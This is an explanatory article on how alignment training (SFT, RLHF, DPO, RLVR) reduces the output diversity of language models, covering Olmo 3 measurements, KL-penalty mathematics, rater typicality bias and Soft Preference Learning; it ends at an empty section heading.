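# Restoring output diversity in aligned language models: training methods, prompting methods and their effect on safety

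## What is output diversity, and how much of it does alignment training remove?

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt many times. It matters when one answer is not enough. A writer may want ten different story ideas, a programmer may want a second attempt at fixing a bug that differs from the first, and people who ask about a contested moral question do not all want the same reply. Companies turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant by training it further to be helpful, be safe and follow instructions. This alignment training also makes the model's answers much more alike. Researchers have proposed changed training objectives and special prompts to restore the variety, but these methods could also bring back harmful answers that alignment training suppressed.

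### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

For the request "Suggest a name for a grey cat", the model therefore assigns some probability to "Smoky", some to "Ash" and a tiny amount to "Thursday". The user sees one response sampled from this distribution. Diversity is a property of the whole distribution, so researchers estimate it by sampling many responses to the same request.

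A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the cat request, it may propose a name, or it may continue with another request, as a web page of pet questions would. Post-training is all the training after this point, and it produces an aligned model. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, such as a human-written reply that proposes "Smoky" and gives a reason. SFT already pushes the model toward a narrow distribution of answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that if each prompt comes with one target answer, a model that can represent any distribution fits the data best by giving that answer probability one.

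In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers, such as "Smoky" and "Gravel", and pick the one they like better. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If raters preferred "Smoky", DPO raises its probability relative to that of "Gravel". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of raters to check answers. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 is rewarded for 408 but not for 398.

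RLHF and DPO normally use a KL penalty to keep the new model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of that training stage. The penalty grows as the new model's distribution of answers moves away from the reference model's, and a coefficient β sets its weight. For example, if the reference model gives "Smoky" a probability of 20% and the new model gives it 95%, the shift increases the penalty.

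Temperature is a sampling setting applied after training. It raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

The last term is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose two models both have a single-attempt accuracy of 50%. One solves every problem half the time, so its pass@2 is 75%. The other always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest, so its pass@2 is still 50%.

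Alignment training is meant to remove some variety. Suppose a base model assigns 80% probability to 1932 as the year a bridge opened. Over five samples, it will answer 1932 about four times and some other year once. A good assistant answers "probably 1932" all five times. So a fall in diversity isn't necessarily harmful, and any measurement of it has to separate the loss of errors from the loss of valid alternatives.

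### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of output diversity count distinct words and phrases. These counts can easily mislead because replies can differ in wording while giving the same answer. For example, sixteen replies to a request for birthday present ideas may open in sixteen different ways and all recommend a book.

Measures of semantic diversity try to get past the wording with a second, smaller model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that texts of similar meaning point in similar directions. The mean cosine distance over all pairs of answers is then a score: near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, near 1 when they have little in common. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_i$,

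$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. The score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K\times K$ table of pairwise similarities divided by $K$, and sum to one. Sixteen copies of one answer score 1, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16. Eight copies of one answer plus eight of an unrelated one score 2, and a split of twelve and four scores about 1.75. The Vendi score is easier to picture than the mean distance, but both use the same embeddings, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

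### Early observations, 2022 to 2024

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, started the early discussion of mode collapse in language models. It took the term from GANs, image generators prone to producing the same few pictures. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly replied, in almost the same words, that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% of its probability on each successive token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it differed much from the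 stock reply.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but the post now opens with a correction stating that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters gave the top score. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in this fine-tuned model than in RLHF models, and some cases in which RLHF models spread their probability more widely than base models did. People still associated mode collapse with preference training. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a web essay, introduces the loss of variety as a side effect of methods like RLHF, though its definition also covers instruction tuning and image generators.

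*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF reduces variety both within and across prompts, so that repeated answers to one request are more alike, and so are answers to different requests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) surveys later studies that trace the loss to different stages: one to the reward step in creative tasks, another to SFT in reasoning, and a third to DPO in storytelling. These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so they could hardly settle which stage was responsible.

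### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) samples four released stages of OLMo-2-7B. It starts from the hypotheses that SFT narrows a base model toward one helpful-assistant style and that DPO narrows it further. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a newer open model family that is better suited to studying how diversity changes across stages because its developers publish the checkpoint after every stage of post-training along three separate routes.

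The researchers tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three from the Think route, three from the Instruct route and six from the RL-Zero route. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data. Think's SFT data contain about 2.3 million worked solutions with written-out reasoning, all from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources, without written-out reasoning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and school mathematics to fiction and contested questions. The researchers removed all reasoning text before measuring diversity, so the scores cover only the final answers.

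The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The mean distance falls from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score falls from about 3.4 to about 1.8, which means that sixteen samples from a finished model contain the equivalent of fewer than two answers with distinct meanings. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Think model's score falls to 1.3.

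A measure of vocabulary alone would have missed much of this loss. On prompts for short fiction, Think's vocabulary becomes more varied during post-training (lexical diversity rises from 0.23 to 0.80), while its stories become more alike (embedding distance drops from 0.54 to 0.20).

DPO appears to remove little diversity from the Think model and much more from the Instruct model, on closely related prompts. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think model having already collapsed before DPO, which leaves little diversity to remove, whereas the Instruct model still has some. Results on individual tasks fit this explanation. DPO removes 63% of base diversity from Instruct on a code-reasoning task and 53% on news summaries, both tasks where Instruct had kept most of its variety through SFT. But the effect of each stage varies by task, and on GSM8K DPO adds 21% before reinforcement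 learning removes 37%.

Instruct's SFT stage starts from the already collapsed Think-SFT checkpoint, so the 38% for Instruct does not show what broad SFT data would do to a fresh base model. The broader data recover a median 40% of the diversity that checkpoint had lost, which shows that a further round of fine-tuning can raise diversity as well as lower it. The likeliest reading is that two teachers give a narrower target than many, and the researchers advise against distilling from one or two models when variety matters. But the routes also differ in their sources, formats and starting points, and nobody has varied the number of teachers alone.

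The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity partly because training changed them little on many tasks. They solve between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On fiction, a judge model prefers them to the base model about half the time, which is no improvement. In the paper's ranking of RL-Zero rewards, those for following instructions preserve the most diversity (99%) and those for passing code tests the least (88%). I would not rely on this ranking alone to design rewards, because a code-trained variant with more training steps scores higher than the shorter run on all eight of the open-ended and instruction tasks.

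Diversity falls most on prompts where a single answer is least appropriate. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the finished Think model loses 78% of the base model's diversity. On fiction, the number of effective answers falls from 6.9 to 2.6 for both finished models, although the judge model rates their stories above the base model's for quality in more than 97% of comparisons. The aligned models are therefore better for someone who reads one story, but may not be for someone who asks for sixteen.

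The low temperature does not explain the gap. Lowering the temperature from 1.0, which the base model's developers recommend, to 0.6 reduces the base model's diversity by 11%, compared with a 62% loss at Think's SFT stage.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Wrong answers are often more varied than right ones, so a model that stops making mistakes will look less diverse even if it can still produce as many correct solutions as before. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, using six tasks where a program can check the result. They measured embedding distance across all 16 answers, then across only the correct ones, to see how much of the drop in diversity remained.

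The paper reports that 83% of the lost diversity remains on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints such as a required format, when only correct answers are counted. The share is 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (short Python exercises) and under 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. The MBPP figure is doubtful because the paper's own scores imply a share of about 65% for the Think model and 62% for the Instruct model. From the base model to the finished Think model, the distance between answers falls from 0.291 to 0.089 over all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 over correct ones. The correct-only score is also subject to a selection effect, because it needs at least two correct answers to a prompt and the base model produces them on fewer, presumably easier, prompts. Despite these doubts, the broad result holds that nearly all the diversity lost on HumanEval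 came from incorrect answers, while most of the loss on IFEval was a real narrowing of the correct ones.

Losing output diversity reduces the benefit of majority voting, which samples a model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, the base model's accuracy rises from 56% with one attempt to 80% with a vote over sixteen, while Think gains only 0.4 points. This contrast slightly overstates the benefit of diversity, because Think already answers 93% correctly and has almost no room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, since an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both start at about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers are twice as diverse, and it gains 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

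Repeated attempts at programming problems tell a similar story. Think leads Instruct on HumanEval with one attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, and trails it with sixteen, 95.7% to 98.2%. (Whether reinforcement learning in general trades later attempts for the first is a separate dispute.)

Voting can also reinforce a mistake. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the majority answer is less accurate than a single sample for every model tested. The paper attributes this to collapse, which amplifies the error when the dominant answer is wrong. Collapse can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also drops for the base model, from 10.0% to 8.6%, and drops more for one of the diverse RL-Zero models than for the finished Think model.

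### Does the reasoning format cause the narrowing?

Think models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this step, more than the learned distribution, might have been what made their answers so similar. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but diversity mostly did not recover. Embedding distance went from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and fell by half on HumanEval.

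The paper states that suppressing the reasoning recovered no diversity on any task, but its per-task scores show a recovery on summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the finished Think model's distance doubles from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, it rises from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. On the news articles, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary dropped from 98% to 50%, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. The scores support the weaker claim that suppressing the reasoning recovered little diversity outside summarization.

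Karouzos and colleagues conclude in their abstract that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by any change in how people use a finished model. Their evidence is a single intervention, removing the chain of thought, which is too little to support so broad a claim. They cite earlier work on the limits of temperature, but their own temperature check covers only the base model, and they did not try prompts that ask an aligned model for several different answers. Their experiment shows that the reasoning format is not the main cause of the collapse, but a better prompt might still reach answers that ordinary sampling misses.

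### Which views disappear

Embedding distance also cannot show which answers went missing. A model might vary its arguments while always reaching the same verdict. Dierking and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each option expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 each toward one side.

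Under SFT, the models picked the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift carried over to subjects absent from training and to answers in the models' own words. More surprisingly, the models complied less and less as training went on when a prompt explicitly told them to answer from the opposite side. With RLHF and DPO, this decline was worse when training kept the model less close to the starting model. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognize which option matched the requested view. In a small share, it could still identify the view but refused to give it. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

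This experiment was deliberately lopsided, and real post-training mixes many objectives, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about any deployed assistant. But the experiment does distinguish the views a model gives by default from those it can still give when asked for them, which a diversity score combines.

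## Why does preference training concentrate a model on a few answers?

RLHF and DPO both train a model toward the distribution of answers that best balances reward against closeness to the reference model. This distribution has an exact solution, which often puts almost all of its probability on very few answers at the settings developers normally use. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to the way training magnifies majority opinion, and others to raters' preference for familiar text. Still others argue that the training objective has a single peak even when many answers are equally good.

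### The distribution that training aims for

For a prompt $x$ and a possible answer $y$, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the answer's probability under the reference model, $\pi(y\mid x)$ for its probability under the model in training, and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. RLHF maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

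The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only when their probabilities match. Multiplying it by β gives the KL penalty.

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r(x,y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

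$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model $\pi$. The second sum is another KL divergence, from $\pi^*$, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

When β is small, the exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model gives "Smoky" and "Ash" the same probability, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy is 2.7 times as likely to answer "Smoky" as "Ash". With β = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and with β = 0.001, more than $10^{43}$ times.

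*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is never zero and so every answer that is possible under the reference model stays possible after training. This is true, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero. An answer's probability can still fall to $10^{-43}$, which is too low for the answer ever to appear in sampling.

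### Majorities become near-certainties

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the optimum greatly overstates majority opinion. Their proof starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards. In this model, the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often raters choose one over the other. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, the best-fitting rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this difference into the optimum gives

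$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Each answer has a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. The same weighting applies to DPO, because DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer "Smoky" to "Gravel", which is odds of 4 to 1, and the reference model gives both names the same probability. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, they become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the trained model answers "Smoky" 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means exponents between 10 and 100.

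The table gives the probability of the more popular of two answers at the optimum, when the reference model gives both the same probability.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal model recommends a higher minimum wage about 99.996% of the time. This version of the proof needs one more assumption, that a single score per answer can reproduce all the raters' choices. No set of scores can do that if, say, most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to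 A.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to choices that nobody cares much about, such as which of two synonyms to use, and claim that the optimum would pick one of the words nearly all the time. Their formula supports this for a slight preference and a small β, as the first row of the table shows, but not for an exact tie, where the equal shares cancel and leave the reference model's ratio. Since a reward model fitted to limited data will rarely score two synonyms exactly the same, the claim may often hold in practice.

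Some amplification is useful. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If 80% of raters pick the better answer and 20% pick the worse one by mistake, the developer wants a model that always gives the better answer. But the formula can't distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion, and it suppresses both.

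In the formula, a weaker KL penalty produces more amplification. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to this penalty, which is misleading if it suggests that the penalty narrows the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty opposes it.

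A narrower version of the complaint about the KL penalty is sound. The penalty combines two separate terms:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the trained model spreads its probability more widely, and the remaining sum is larger when the model puts more probability on answers that are likely under the reference model. Because β multiplies both terms, a developer who raises it to get more spread also pulls the model back toward the reference model. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives each term its own coefficient.

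### Raters prefer familiar text

The majority amplification explanation takes raters' preferences as given. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these preferences already lean toward unoriginal answers. It cites psychological research suggesting that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text seems truer and better written when it is easy to process. From this, the paper predicts a typicality bias, meaning that raters tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

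A base model's probabilities offer a convenient measure of how conventional a text is, because the base model has learned to predict a vast amount of ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=m(x,y)+\epsilon(x)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $m$ is the answer's true merit, $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

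$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{m(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where the exponent γ equals $1+\alpha/\beta$, so any typicality bias makes it greater than 1. Among answers of equal merit, only $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ matters. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 78%, 17% and 5%. The effect is the same as sampling whole jokes at a temperature of one third. As γ grows, the trained model converges on the base model's most likely joke.

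An unconventional answer can still become more likely than a typical one if its advantage in true merit exceeds $(\alpha+\beta)$ times the log of the ratio of the typical answer's base probability to its own. The theory therefore predicts the worst collapse in tasks like joke writing, where many answers are about equally good, and less collapse where quality varies widely.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset whose raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, the response with the higher likelihood under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

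This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with predictability, but weaker evidence that they reward predictability itself. Two equally correct explanations can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and clear writing may also be easier for a base model to predict. In that case, part of the measured α would reflect real quality.

The measured α also can't go straight into the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over all its tokens. Ignoring this difference, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give γ = 6.7, which is severe sharpening. If the reward instead contains 0.57 times the per-token average, then for answers of $T$ tokens

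$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

This equals about 3.9 for a two-token name but only 1.03 for a 200-token story. These values are only illustrations, since helpfulness scores may not be on the same scale as the rewards used in training. But they show that the HelpSteer result alone does not establish how much typicality bias narrows long answers.

The size of the effect also depends on the training settings, because β is in the denominator of γ. Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a more fundamental cause than flaws in the algorithm, and it could narrow a model even with a perfect reward model and optimizer. But with a large enough β, the same biased data would narrow it only slightly.

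### An objective with one peak

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the optimal distribution, $\pi^*$, would be diverse if training worked perfectly. It shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to moving the model toward $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ has only one peak, then better optimization, more computing power and better exploration will only bring the model closer to that peak. The paper calls a distribution multimodal if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and $\pi^*$ usually doesn't meet this definition.

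Their analysis rests on the ratio between two answers, in which the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When rewards differ and β is small, the last term dominates, and nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. This happens in the "Smoky" and "Ash" example, where β is 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus doesn't help, because the probabilities still depend exponentially on the difference in rewards.

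When rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Suppose the reference model produces a standard proof 10% of the time, an unusual but valid proof 0.1% of the time, and wrong proofs otherwise. With β = 0.1, the optimum produces the standard proof about 99% of the time and the unusual one about 1%. Training makes the unusual proof ten times as common, but it is still a hundred times rarer than the standard one. Lowering β removes the remaining wrong proofs without changing this ratio.

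GX-Chen and colleagues count this case as a failure because their definition requires both proofs to be common. Someone who only wants to keep the base model's variety could call it a success, since the balance between the valid proofs hasn't changed. The equal-reward result explains why reinforcement learning doesn't create a more even spread of correct answers, but not how a model could lose variety it already had among them.

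When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, only one value of β makes them equally likely. In one of the paper's simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer answer has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15 the common answer is slightly more likely, at β = 0.10 the higher-reward answer is nearly twice as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Because the required β is different for every pair of answers, no single β can make them all equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards of good answers instead.

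### Would a different KL penalty help?

The standard penalty, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalizes a trained model for dropping any of them. Reverse KL is often said to settle on one peak of a distribution and forward KL to cover all of them, so some researchers recommend forward KL for diversity.

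GX-Chen and colleagues trace the reputation to models that are too simple for the distribution they have to match. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks must either sit on one of them or stretch across both. A language model can represent both peaks, so it can match such a target with either kind of KL. What matters then is the target itself, and with a forward-KL penalty the optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

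where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. (This holds as long as some answer with the highest reward is possible under the reference model.) Two answers with equal rewards again keep the ratio they had in the reference model. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the probability again concentrates on the best-scoring answers.

Forward KL concentrates the model much less than reverse KL when β is small, though. For two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a reference probability of one half, the penalties give almost the same result at β = 0.1. The better answer gets 73% with reverse KL and 71% with forward KL. At β = 0.001, the lower-scoring answer has less than one chance in $10^{43}$ with reverse KL, but 0.5% with forward KL. A model trained with the forward-KL penalty would still look collapsed over sixteen samples,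 but would probably produce the other answer a few times in a thousand.

This calculation reduces the disagreement between GX-Chen and colleagues and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that RLVR research has neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a way to preserve multi-attempt performance. The kind of penalty can make a large difference when β is small, but no penalty in this comparison raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward.

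### Do trained models reach the optimum?

Majority amplification, the exponent γ and the single peak are mathematical results about $\pi^*$ that depend on assumptions about raters and rewards. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach $\pi^*$. The diversity losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 suggest that it often doesn't, because DPO removed far less diversity than million-to-one odds would imply.

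GX-Chen and colleagues tested their diagnosis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

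The experiment shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can eliminate variety among equally good answers, but it fits the equal-reward theorem poorly. At the optimum, the model would keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that produces only 1s has gone past the optimum unless 2s were extremely rare to begin with. A run that settled on 2 would have favored the answer the starting model gave less often. The course of training probably contributed to the collapse. This explanation is closer to the one in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which analyzes how the ratio between two outcomes changes during idealized training.

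Some RLVR runs use no KL penalty, and *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, points out that the description of training as movement toward $\pi^*$ doesn't apply to them. Without a penalty, every way of dividing probability among equally rewarded correct answers earns the same average reward, so whether the model stays varied or collapses depends on how training proceeds.

### Narrow demonstrations and chat templates

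These arguments don't apply to SFT, which uses neither raters' comparisons nor a KL penalty. As RLHF Book notes, SFT minimizes a forward KL from the training data to the model, so the model learns to cover whatever the data contain. When the data are narrow, as with the data from the two teachers of Olmo 3's Think model, a model that covers them well is narrow too.

The chat format can narrow a model's answers further. Chat models receive each request inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without this template in five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks. When they asked for random news 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the bare prompt also produced sport, health and politics. Removing the template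 increased diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, it doubled the average embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.19 to 0.38.

The template's special markers explain only part of the loss of diversity. Replacing them with meaningless ones raised diversity only slightly, and even with plain "user" and "assistant" labels, diversity stayed well below that of the bare request. Yun and colleagues also found that the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of each reply was consistently lower with the template. They conclude that the template restricts the model to a narrow range of replies early in the reply.

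Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B model with the standard template. When they removed the template at test time, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%, and a reward model gave its answers to general requests lower scores. Part of the extra variety from removing the template may therefore come from worse answers.

Fine-tuning the same base model without a template from the start worked better. This version was more diverse than the templated one on eight of the nine tasks, scored 44% on GSM8K and gave better answers to general requests, but it did worse on HumanEval (13% against 16%). The comparison covers one small model after SFT alone, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would remain after preference training.

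## How can preference training be changed so that variety survives?

When β is small, RLHF and DPO train a model to give an answer almost every time, even if only 80% of raters prefer it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss that DPO minimizes or the answers it compares. Their methods differ most in where they move the probability they take from the favorite answer. Some spread it over all the other answers, and others only over answers that pass a quality test.

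Each DPO training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the trained model favors $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the reference model does.

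### Soft Preference Learning

In Soft Preference Learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues give the KL penalty's entropy term its own coefficient, α, and keep β for the term that favors answers likely under the reference model:

$$J_{\text{SPL}}(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Raising α therefore spreads the model's answers out without pulling them toward the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. SPL also has a version that, like DPO, needs no reward model:

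$$L_{\text{SPL}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, the answer's weight at the optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. The exponent on the raters' preferences now depends only on α.

Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer "Smoky" to "Gravel" and that the reference model favors neither. SPL with α = 0.1 gives the same million-to-one odds as DPO with β = 0.1. With α = 0.5 the odds are $4^2$, or 16 to 1, so the model answers "Smoky" 94% of the time. With α = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, so the model answers "Smoky" 80% of the time, matching the raters.

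The match is only approximate when the reference model gives the two names unequal probabilities. If it makes "Smoky" ten times as likely as "Gravel", then with α = 1 and β = 0.1 the odds become $4\times10^{0.1}$, or about 5 to 1, and "Smoky" gets 83%.

A model that matches its raters' preferences also reproduces their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL performed best between α = β and α = 1, and they suggest noisy preference data as one reason. Most of the proportionality is lost in this compromise. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the setting used for their example stories, an answer preferred by 80% of raters still makes up 99.9% of the model's output.

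### A temperature for whole answers

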